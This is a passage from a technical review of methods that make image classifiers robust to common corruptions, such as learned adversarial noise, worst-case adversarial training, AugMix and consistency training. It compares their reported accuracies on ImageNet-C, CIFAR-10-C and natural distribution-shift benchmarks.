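| Generator layers | Adjustable numbers | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Non-noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 75.1% | 49.5% | 46.6% |
| 2 | 143 | 75.5% | 50.8% | 47.2% |
| 3 | 563 | 75.3% | 50.7% | 47.2% |
| 4 (standard) | 983 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% |
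| 5 | 1,403 | 74.0% | 50.7% | 47.0% |

The smallest generator did about as well as plain Gaussian noise overall. Its 12 parameters, nine weights and three offsets, can stretch, mix and shift the three colour values at each position. If this single layer has no ReLU, like the last layer of the standard generator, its noise remains Gaussian before clipping, so training the classifier on Gaussian noise with harmful colour combinations brought almost no extra benefit. Adding a second layer was enough for most of ANT's gain, probably because the generator could then change the shape of the noise distribution.

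The table also shows roughly how much scores vary for reasons that have little to do with the method. Generators with two to five layers gave non-noise accuracies between 47.0% and 47.7%, a spread as large as ANT's advantage over Gaussian noise. They averaged 47.3%, only 0.2 points above the Gaussian result. Corruption accuracy averaged 50.8%, so the overall advantage of about 1.4 points looks more reliable. The five-layer generator clearly lowered clean accuracy, to 74.0%.

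Rusak and colleagues also trained a classifier on noise sampled randomly from the learned distribution. Corruption accuracy was again 51.1%, and non-noise accuracy was 47.3%. They do not specify whether the distributions were fixed beforehand. If the distributions were fixed, a collection of learned noises could replace adversarial training of the two networks with almost no loss of accuracy.

The evidence lacks a comparison with varied noise that no generator optimised, such as random mixtures of mild grain, strong grain and isolated extreme values. Yuan and colleagues' heavy-tailed noise, which needs no generator, is a step towards this comparison. Rusak and colleagues tried wider mixtures of Gaussian levels, with σ up to 0.6, but changing the level of Gaussian noise does not change the shape of its distribution before clipping. The generator's second layer seems to add that change in shape.

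### Noise correlated between neighbouring pixels

Snow and rain cover several neighbouring pixels at once, which noise drawn independently for each pixel cannot reproduce. In a second version of ANT, Rusak and colleagues therefore replaced the 1×1 filters in one of the generator's layers with 3×3 filters. Each noise value then depends on the random draws at nine positions. Directly adjacent values share six of these draws, so the noise can form small specks and streaks.

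This gives the generator more ways to harm the classifier. To keep the training loss and accuracy similar, the researchers reduced the noise length from 135 to 70, or from about 0.35 to 0.18 per pixel value. The next table compares the two versions on some of the corruptions.

| Test images | Gaussian, σ = 0.5 | ANT 1×1 | ANT 3×3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 35% | 36% | 39% |
| Frost | 44% | 46% | 46% |
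| Defocus blur | 47% | 47% | 44% |
| Zoom blur | 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Contrast | 39% | 43% | 41% |
| Non-noise accuracy | 47.1% | 47.7% | 47.0% |
| All 15 corruptions | 49.4% | 51.1% | 50.4% |
| Clean images | 75.9% | 76.0% | 76.1% |

The 3×3 version scored 3 points higher on snow than the 1×1 version, which Rusak and colleagues attribute to its noise resembling snow. It did worse on blur and contrast, and its accuracy on non-noise corruptions was no better than with plain Gaussian noise. A developer who expects snowy images might still prefer it.

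The weaker noise may have caused the losses on blur. Training on mixed Gaussian levels also used weaker noise and gave similarly low scores on defocus and zoom blur. Because the 3×3 version changed both the correlation and the strength of the noise, the experiment cannot separate their effects. Rusak and colleagues suggest combining generators with different correlation lengths in future work.

Rusak and colleagues put ANT 1×1's overall score in brackets because its noise can resemble the benchmark's. They don't bracket ANT 3×3's score, arguing that correlated noise is different enough. But a 3×3 filter with eight of its nine weights at zero works exactly like a 1×1 filter, so the ANT 3×3 generator can produce all the noise that the ANT 1×1 generator can. The two methods also had practically the same accuracy on the noise group, at 64%. ANT 3×3's overall score of 50.4% therefore needs the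 same caution as the others, and non-noise accuracy is the safer comparison.

### A generator that helps the classifier resist attacks

*Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness* (Madaan, Shin and Hwang, 2020) adapted the generator to train a classifier to resist several kinds of worst-case attack at once. Each kind limits either the largest change to any pixel value, the sum of all changes or the length of the overall change. Training against only one kind often gives little protection from the others.

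Their generator receives the picture as well as random numbers, so its noise can differ from picture to picture. It has four layers with 3×3 filters and a residual connection, modelled on ANT's design. The main difference is its goal. The ANT generator tries to raise the classifier's loss, while this one looks for noise that makes the classifier more resistant after training on it. For each batch, the program does the following:

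1. Choose one kind of attack at random and compute attacked versions of the pictures.
2. Add the generator's noise to the clean pictures and make a temporary update to the classifier on the result.
3. Measure the temporary classifier's loss on the attacked pictures, and adjust the generator to lower it.
4. Generate new noise and update the real classifier on the attacked pictures, with a penalty if its outputs for the clean, attacked and noisy versions of a picture disagree.

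Madaan and colleagues also trained a version with random Gaussian noise in place of the generator's output. Replacing the random noise with learned noise raised average accuracy under the three kinds of attack from 55.4% to 57.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 53.5% to 57.4% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. Most of the resistance still came from the rest of the method. Learned noise also slightly improved clean accuracy on both datasets, but it increased training time on CIFAR-10 from 6.8 to 8.4 hours.

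They also tested the method on CIFAR-10-C, where its average error was 16.6%, compared with 21.8% to 25.1% for three other methods that train against several attacks. The largest differences were on fog and contrast. This time, their training also included the benchmark's four held-out corruptions. A network trained only against attacks that limit the sum of changes had the same average error of 16.6%. The comparison includes no version without the generator, so we can't tell from it whether the learned noise helped with common corruptions.

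The same study includes an independent run of ANT. On CIFAR-10, the ANT network had a clean accuracy of 94.6%, compared with 94.7% for the ordinary network, but its accuracy was 0% under each of the three kinds of attack. Results were similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small pictures in 200 classes, where its accuracy under attack averaged 5.6%, compared with 5.1% for the ordinary network. These results are expected because ANT never trains on changes fitted to a single picture.

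Rusak and colleagues had found some resistance to attacks, but they used much weaker ones. Their attacker could change an ImageNet picture by a length of only 0.12, compared with 0.5 for the CIFAR-10 attacks in the later study. Under the weaker attacks, accuracy was 41.1% for the ordinary network, 49.0% after Gaussian training and 50.1% after ANT, so Gaussian training alone gave almost all of the improvement.

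In the independent run, ANT took 0.7 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.4 for ordinary training, and 1.2 hours on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with 0.9. Training against several attacks took between 5.5 and 27 hours on the same datasets, depending on the method, so training against learned noise is fairly fast. The run did not measure the ANT network's accuracy on common corruptions, so it provides no evidence for or against the advantage over Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C.

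### From learned noise to learned corruptions

A generator that only adds noise cannot blur an image or change its colours in a way that depends on the content. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) used larger image-to-image networks, such as those trained to compress images or increase their resolution. With its original weights, such a network returns an image close to its input, but small changes to the weights corrupt the output.

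For each picture, AdversarialAugment searches for the change in an image-to-image network's weights that most increases the classifier's loss. It limits the change in every layer to a fixed fraction of that layer's weights, 1.5% for two of the networks on CIFAR-10. It also reduces the change if the resulting image differs too much from the original on a standard measure of image similarity. The corruptions include local and global colour shifts and vary with the network. The resolution-enhancing network preserves fine detail, while the compression network loses it and adds grid-like artifacts.

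This approach is closer to worst-case adversarial training than ANT is, because the maximum is again taken for each image before averaging. But the changes must pass through an image-generating network, so they look more like real corruptions than ordinary attacks do.

AdversarialAugment, combined with AugMix and DeepAugment, reached an average error of 7.83% on CIFAR-10-C. DeepAugment, which distorts the weights of similar networks by hand-written random rules, had an error of 8.11%. The difference of about 0.3 points is small, and it does not isolate the effect of searching for harmful corruptions, because the better result also uses DeepAugment. Still, it fits the results for ANT, where random noise already gave most of the benefit.

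In 2026, Wiemann and colleagues returned to fixed noise with a method that alternates clean and noisy epochs, also to prevent forgetting. They argue that switching only once between clean and noisy images, in either direction, risks losing what the network learned in the first phase. Repeated alternation serves much the same purpose as ANT's saved generators, but it needs no second network and almost no extra computation.

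In experiments by Wiemann and colleagues, whether impulse or Gaussian noise worked better depended on the architecture. An ANT generator can produce Gaussian noise and something close to impulse noise, so it might find the better type for each architecture automatically. But Wiemann and colleagues did not include ANT in their comparison, and Rusak and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks.

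Other recent gains come from changing the training pictures. Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, trained on generated pictures and used style transfer, which redraws a picture with the textures of another. They reached an average accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C. They found that style transfer made the generated pictures less realistic by a standard measure but surprisingly useful for training.

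## Results against other training methods and on natural images

Noise training is one of several ways to make a classifier more robust by altering its training images. The most closely related method is worst-case adversarial training, which computes a small harmful change for each image. Two studies reached different conclusions about whether it helps against common corruptions, mainly because they used changes of different sizes.

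### Worst-case adversarial training

Rusak and colleagues tested networks that other researchers had trained to resist adversarial attacks and published. On ImageNet-C, a ResNet-50 trained this way had an accuracy of 29.1%, compared with 39.2% for an ordinary one. For the larger ResNet-152, the figures were 35.0% and 45.0%. The losses were especially large on fog and contrast, but the ResNet-50's overall accuracy on corruptions other than noise was also about 10 points lower.

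In a separate test, the attack-resistant ResNet-50 classified 60.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 75.2% for the ordinary network. This gap is larger than the one on corrupted images, so the attack-resistant network's low score on ImageNet-C may largely reflect that it is a weaker classifier in general.

Kireev and colleagues trained their own ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied the radius, which is the maximum length of the change to each picture. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10-C for some radii. A radius of 0 corresponds to ordinary training.

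| Radius | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 corruptions | 74.6% | 78.2% | 81.9% | 83.4% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 73.7% |
| Gaussian noise | 47.1% | 59.6% | 76.0% | 83.4% | 85.1% | 83.8% | 78.4% |
| Glass blur | 56.6% | 62.7% | 72.9% | 77.2% | 81.6% | 81.5% | 76.7% |
| Brightness | 93.3% | 93.2% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 90.2% | 85.4% | 79.0% |
| Fog | 88.5% | 86.7% | 80.8% | 77.5% | 71.5% | 61.5% | 54.1% |

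The best radius overall was 0.1, compared with the 0.5 common in research on attacks. At a radius of 1, the network did slightly worse than an ordinary one. Limiting the change to each pixel value showed the same pattern. Allowing a change of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale raised corruption accuracy to 82.7%, but the standard eight steps lowered it to 73.8%.

This explains most of the disagreement. Networks that resist strong attacks are trained on large image changes, which greatly reduces their general accuracy. The published networks also had not been tuned for common corruptions. Fog is an exception because accuracy on it fell at every radius.

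Tuning the radius helped much less on larger images. On ImageNet-100-C, the corrupted version of the 100-class ImageNet subset, the best radius raised corruption accuracy only from 47.5% to 48.4%. Even so, tuning avoided the large losses that Rusak and colleagues found.

One reason may be that the corruptions are much larger than the changes used in training. The mildest Gaussian noise in CIFAR-10-C moves an image by about 2.2, or 22 times the best radius. In ImageNet-C, the mildest Gaussian noise moves an image by about 31, roughly 150 times the largest radius that Kireev and colleagues tried on ImageNet-100. Robustness to tiny changes may not extend that far, but nobody has tested this explanation.

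### How it compares with Gaussian noise

The next table compares the tuned methods on CIFAR-10-C. The group averages are calculated from the results for individual corruptions.

| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Noise group | Non-noise accuracy | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% | 80.1% | 88.5% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 93.2% | 85.0% | 89.8% | 83.9% | 78.7% |
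| Worst-case, radius 0.1 | 93.6% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.8% | 77.5% |
| RLAT | 93.1% | 84.1% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 76.7% |
| AdvProp | 94.7% | 82.9% | 76.9% | 84.8% | 88.2% |

Training on Gaussian noise and worst-case training performed about equally well on corruptions outside the noise group. Training on Gaussian noise had the higher overall score only because it did better on noise, which the classifier had seen in training. Worst-case training raised accuracy on noise by 29 points without using any of the benchmark's corruptions. It took 1.3 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.8 hours for ordinary training.

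RLAT is Kireev and colleagues' variant, which also changes the activations inside the network. It approximates a limit on how different two pictures look rather than on how much the pixels change. AdvProp, an older method, trains on both clean and attacked pictures, with separate normalisation layers for each. These layers rescale the activations using their typical mean and spread. The finished network uses only the normalisation layers for clean pictures.

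AdvProp had the best non-noise accuracy and lost almost no accuracy on fog, but its gain on noise was the smallest of the four methods. AdvProp's separate normalisation layers might also protect a noise-trained network from losing accuracy on fog, but Kireev and colleagues did not try them with Gaussian noise.

### AugMix, stylized images and combinations

Rusak and colleagues compared their own networks on ImageNet-C with ResNet-50 networks trained with AugMix or on stylized images, which are made by style transfer. Neither of these methods adds pixel noise. The noise-group averages are approximate.

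| Training | Clean images | All 15 corruptions | Noise group | Non-noise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 39.2% | 27% | 42.3% |
| Stylized images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 40% | 46.6% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 40% | 50.4% |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.5 | 75.9% | 49.4% | 58% | 47.1% |
| ANT 1×1 | 76.0% | 51.1% | 65% | 47.7% |
| ANT 1×1 and stylized images | 74.9% | 52.2% | 64% | 49.2% |
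| ANT 3×3 | 76.1% | 50.4% | 64% | 47.0% |
| ANT 3×3 and stylized images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 61% | 50.6% |

Gaussian noise and ANT beat AugMix overall, but only because of the noise group. On the other 12 corruptions, AugMix was about 3 points better than either, and it had the highest clean accuracy. AugMix's advantage may come partly from training on images that resemble the test corruptions. One of its operations reduces the number of brightness levels, and Rusak and colleagues note that the result looks much like JPEG compression.

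Adding stylized images to ANT 3×3 gave the highest corruption accuracy in the study, 52.6%. Accuracy rose by 3.6 points on non-noise corruptions but fell by about 3 points on noise and 2 points on clean images. Each batch contained 25% clean, 30% stylized and 45% noisy images. The clean share was half that of ANT alone, which could explain part of the loss in clean accuracy. The combination was no better than AugMix alone on non-noise corruptions, and its clean accuracy was 3.4 points lower.

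Kireev and colleagues made a similar comparison with smaller ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet-100. They also added RLAT to most of the methods.

| Training | Clean images | Corruption accuracy | Clean images, with RLAT | Corruption accuracy, with RLAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% | 86.5% | 48.8% |
| AugMix | 86.7% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| Stylized images | 86.6% | 53.7% | 86.5% | 54.3% |
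| Gaussian noise on half the images | 83.8% | 55.2% | not tested | not tested |
| ANT 3×3 | 85.9% | 57.7% | 85.3% | 58.3% |
| AugMix with consistency penalty | 88.4% | 59.3% | 87.1% | 61.1% |

ANT 3×3 scored 2.5 points higher than Gaussian noise training on corrupted images and 2.1 points higher on clean ones. This supports training on learned noise, but the ANT network started from trained weights and the Gaussian one from random weights, which may explain some of the difference. ANT did particularly well at the highest severity, scoring 39.3%, compared with 34.8% for Gaussian noise and 29.5% for AugMix without the penalty.

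RLAT raised the corruption accuracy of every method it was combined with, but it raised ANT's by only 0.6 points and lowered ANT's clean accuracy by the same amount. The consistency penalty, which trains the network to give similar outputs for a clean picture and two altered copies, made a larger difference and raised AugMix's corruption accuracy by 7 points.

### Consistency training at several noise levels

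Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis apply the same idea to Gaussian noise. Their method, DiGN, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{\sigma\sim U[0,\sigma_{\max}]}\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\Big[D\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean picture. In the second, $p_\theta$ denotes the network's output probabilities, and $D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_c p_c\log(p_c/q_c)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If a network gives "cat" 90% and "dog" 10% on the clean picture but 60% and 40% on the noisy one, the divergence is 0.23. The weight λ controls how much the divergence counts in the loss.

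For each picture, the program makes a few noisy copies, drawing a new noise level σ between 0 and a maximum for each one, and averages the divergence over them. Drawing a new level each time is meant to prevent the network from adapting to a single σ. The maximum was 0.2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes) and 0.6 for Tiny-ImageNet.

The next table gives results for ResNet-18 networks, averaged over three training runs. The noise columns leave out Gaussian noise. They cover impulse, shot and speckle noise for the two CIFAR datasets, and impulse and shot noise for Tiny-ImageNet.

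| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, noise | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, noise | Tiny-ImageNet, clean | Tiny-ImageNet, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.3% | 60.3% | 75.8% | 30.6% | 59.1% | 24.5% |
| AugMix | 94.9% | 85.0% | 76.4% | 57.0% | 60.4% | 31.3% |
| Varied noise, usual loss | 91.6% | 89.9% | 67.8% | 65.5% | 51.3% | 37.3% |
| DiGN | 93.6% | 90.9% | 72.8% | 68.4% | 56.0% | 39.5% |

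Most of the improvement on unseen noise came from the varied Gaussian noise. The consistency penalty added 1 to 3 points on noise and recovered 2 to 5 points of clean accuracy. However, the version with the usual loss adds noise to every image, while DiGN also computes a loss on clean images. Some of the penalty's apparent benefit may therefore come from keeping clean images in training. A version with half the images clean would have been a fairer comparison.

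Impulse noise is a harder test than shot or speckle noise, which resemble Gaussian noise. On CIFAR-10 with impulse noise, DiGN scored 89.4% and the ordinary network 57.1%. Another method, which trained at a fixed σ of 0.1 and averaged its predictions over ten noisy copies, scored 80.2%. This suggests that training with varied noise levels transfers better, although the two methods also differed in maximum noise strength and in how they made predictions.

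In an early experiment by Hendrycks and Dietterich, five epochs of stability training with uniform noise made a ResNet-50 worse. DiGN succeeded with 150 epochs of training from random weights on much smaller images. A weakness of DiGN's results is that Tsiligkaridis and Tsiligkaridis kept the version of each network with the highest clean accuracy on the test set and chose the settings by accuracy on the benchmark's noise.

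They also combined DiGN with AugMix in a wider ResNet-18. The last columns below, calculated from the published averages, cover the 15 corruptions that are not noise, including three of the benchmark's held-out ones.

| Training | CIFAR-10, three noises | CIFAR-100, three noises | CIFAR-10, other corruptions | CIFAR-100, other corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.0% | 39.2% | 82.3% | 58.3% |
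| DiGN | 91.8% | 70.5% | 86.9% | 63.5% |
| AugMix | 85.7% | 58.8% | 90.9% | 67.3% |
| Both | 92.7% | 72.0% | 92.0% | 69.1% |

DiGN is better on noise, AugMix is better on the other corruptions, and combining them beats either alone on both groups. The combination is also slightly more accurate on clean images. But adding noise to AugMix training improves accuracy on non-noise corruptions by only 1 to 2 points.

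### Noise in recent training recipes

Recent methods still use noise, usually alongside other techniques. In 2025, Siedel and colleagues reached 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C with a network trained using generated pictures, style transfer, TrivialAugment (which applies one randomly chosen transformation to each picture), random erasing and patches of noise. NoisyMix, the previous best method, also adds noise, and it scored 92.8% when they trained it for the same 600 epochs.

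Their shorter experiments show how the benefit of noise depends on the rest of the training setup. The first row of the next table adds only noise. The other two also add random erasing, but erasing alone improved an ordinary network by less than 2 points on each dataset.

| Recipe before the addition | Added | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny-ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random erasing | Noise | 72.9% → 85.0% | 48.8% → 62.4% | 26.4% → 27.5% |
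| TrivialAugment | Erasing and noise | 87.1% → 91.7% | 65.0% → 71.2% | 39.6% → 40.3% |
| Generated pictures, style transfer and TrivialAugment | Erasing and noise | 91.4% → 92.4% | 71.1% → 72.9% | 49.3% → 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10-C, the gain from training with noise shrinks from 12 points to 1 as the training recipe improves. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, the gain is small even before these improvements, and the best network was trained without noise. Differences of about 1 point are uncertain because Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs.

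They left out every type of noise in the benchmark, though they could still use similar types such as uniform noise. They also tested the networks on a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in the standard benchmark. On this set, adding noise to random erasing raised accuracy by 3.0 points for CIFAR-10 and 3.6 for CIFAR-100. These gains are about a quarter of those on the standard benchmarks, which therefore overstate how much the noise helps with unfamiliar corruptions.

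When Siedel and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on Tiny-ImageNet for 20 epochs, the best recipe combined generated pictures, style transfer and TrivialAugment, without noise. It reached 62.0% corruption accuracy, compared with 57.7% for TrivialAugment, erasing and noise, and 54.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Using noise to select filters

A 2026 method uses noise without training the classifier on noisy pictures. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Suppress and Diversify*, select filters in a network's first stage whose outputs change little when a picture is corrupted. The method has four steps:

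1. After each of several early epochs, pass a batch of clean pictures and copies with altered contrast and added noise through the first stage.
2. Score how similar the outputs are for the clean and corrupted copies, and keep the best set of filters found so far.
3. Retain the more robust half of this set, and replace the other half with shuffled, flipped or transposed copies of the retained filters.
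4. Freeze these filters and train the rest of the network as usual.

This method takes less than a second per scored epoch. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, or to 46.3% with strong augmentation. In 2020, Gaussian fine-tuning reached 49.4% from the same baseline, partly because it trained the model on Gaussian noise, which is one of the corruptions in the test.

Noise does not seem essential to the method. With a ResNet-18, scoring filters with contrast changes and noise raised corruption accuracy from 32.9% to 34.9%, while scoring them with low-frequency disturbances raised it to 34.8%. Repeated runs of the method ranged from 34.2% to 37.6%, so the difference is too small to show which scoring works better.

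The results nevertheless resemble those of noise training. Yang and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with a modern recipe that used 600 epochs and several augmentations, but no Gaussian noise. Selecting filters reduced this network's error relative to AlexNet from 67.5% to 57.0% on Gaussian noise and from 80.7% to 54.7% on pixelation. It increased the error from 48.8% to 52.5% on fog and from 46.4% to 50.2% on brightness, and lowered clean accuracy by 1.2 points. A network can evidently develop this pattern without being trained directly on noisy images.

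The modern recipe alone gave an mCE of 66.5%, close to the 64.5% that Rusak and colleagues obtained by adding Gaussian noise to an older recipe. With selected filters, the mCE fell to 61.5%, slightly below ANT's 62.5%. ConvNeXt-base, a newer convolutional network from 2022, made a larger difference, with an mCE of 53.6% without added noise and 50.7% with selected filters.

### Large pretrained models

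Models pretrained on web images do well on ImageNet-C without being deliberately trained on noise. In *LAION-C*, Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, including large transformers and ConvNeXt networks trained on web collections and then on ImageNet. Average accuracy on the 16-class version of ImageNet-C was around 60% or higher.

These models differ in architecture, size and training data, so the comparison does not show how much adding noise would help. In the closest controlled experiment, Wiemann and colleagues used a pretrained ViT-B/16 and found that Gaussian noise helped very little on corruptions other than noise once the baseline was strong. None of these studies compared web-scale models trained with and without added noise, so the value of noise at that scale is unknown.

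### Natural changes in the images

All the results so far come from test images corrupted by software. Photographs from a new source can differ in other ways, such as viewpoint, background, lighting and how people chose them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* compared 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that improved robustness to natural changes, but it still left large performance gaps.

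This correlation is across 204 models that differ in many ways. It could be weak even if a method helps on natural images, because differences in architecture and data would hide the method's effect. Measuring the effect of noise training requires comparing models with the same architecture and dataset that differ only in training method.

Kireev and colleagues come close to this with their ResNet-18 networks, which they tested on three further image sets, using only the classes shared with ImageNet-100. ImageNet-A contains real photographs collected because classifiers get them wrong, often with unusual backgrounds or partly hidden objects. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures, embroidery and other depictions of objects. The third set, stylized ImageNet, is synthetic.

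| Training | ImageNet-100-C | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stylized ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.5% | 5.9% | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| Gaussian noise on half the images | 55.2% | 5.7% | 32.6% | 18.9% |
| ANT 3×3 | 57.7% | 5.6% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Worst-case | 48.4% | 5.5% | 33.2% | 17.7% |
| AugMix | 52.3% | 5.5% | 31.5% | 20.1% |
| Stylized images | 53.7% | 6.5% | 35.1% | 62.5% |

Gaussian noise training and ANT improved accuracy on corrupted images by 8 and 10 points, respectively, but did not improve it on ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. They improved accuracy on stylized images by 2 to 4 points, which makes sense if noise training reduces reliance on fine texture. Training on stylized images helped most on ImageNet-R, though only by 1.9 points.

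A half-point difference on ImageNet-A could easily be chance, because the set has 7,500 pictures in 200 classes, and probably only about a tenth of those classes are in ImageNet-100. Even so, the experiment makes it very unlikely that the gain on natural images is as large as the one on ImageNet-100-C. It is weaker evidence about ordinary photographs from a new source, because ImageNet-A is unusually hard and ImageNet-R depicts objects in other media. Kireev and colleagues also chose each method's settings by its accuracy on ImageNet-100-C, so other settings might have done better on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

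Photographs taken in real bad weather are closer to what the benchmarks imitate. Yang and colleagues tested their filter selection on six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. With synthetic corruptions, it improved the overlap between predicted and correct regions by about 4 points on average. On real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and at night, the same six types of network gained less than 1 point on average, and two of them got slightly worse. This experiment did not use noise training, but it shows that most of a gain on simulated conditions can disappear in real ones.

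Training on synthetic corruptions does sometimes help with natural images. Kireev and colleagues cite an earlier study in which better robustness to synthetic blur also helped with naturally blurred photographs. Matching a particular synthetic corruption to its real counterpart may matter more than a high average over 15 corruptions. The corresponding test for noise training would use real, grainy photographs taken in low light, which none of the comparisons above tests separately.

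### A benchmark for less familiar corruptions

Li and colleagues also found evidence that web-trained models have seen corruptions like those in ImageNet-C during training. They compared datasets using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how far apart two collections of images are in a network's internal features. The distance from LAION, a collection of web images, was about 40 for ImageNet-C and about 70 for their new benchmark, LAION-C. Both distances also include ordinary differences in subject matter, so only the gap between them is very informative about the corruptions.

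LAION-C uses six deliberately artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, covering it with geometric shapes, and changing its brightness in a checkerboard pattern. The accuracy of nine web-trained models varied much more than on older benchmarks, with a standard deviation of about 27 points compared with an average of about 10. In a laboratory test with 19 people, the best models matched or outperformed the best human observers.

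Many models score low on LAION-C, but this is weaker evidence that its distortions are unfamiliar, because a distortion can also be hard when it hides the object. Li and colleagues set the highest intensity so that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. LAION-C is also no closer to natural photographs than ImageNet-C is. It could be used to test whether noise training helps with distortions that resemble neither the noise nor the web pictures, but Li and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without noise.
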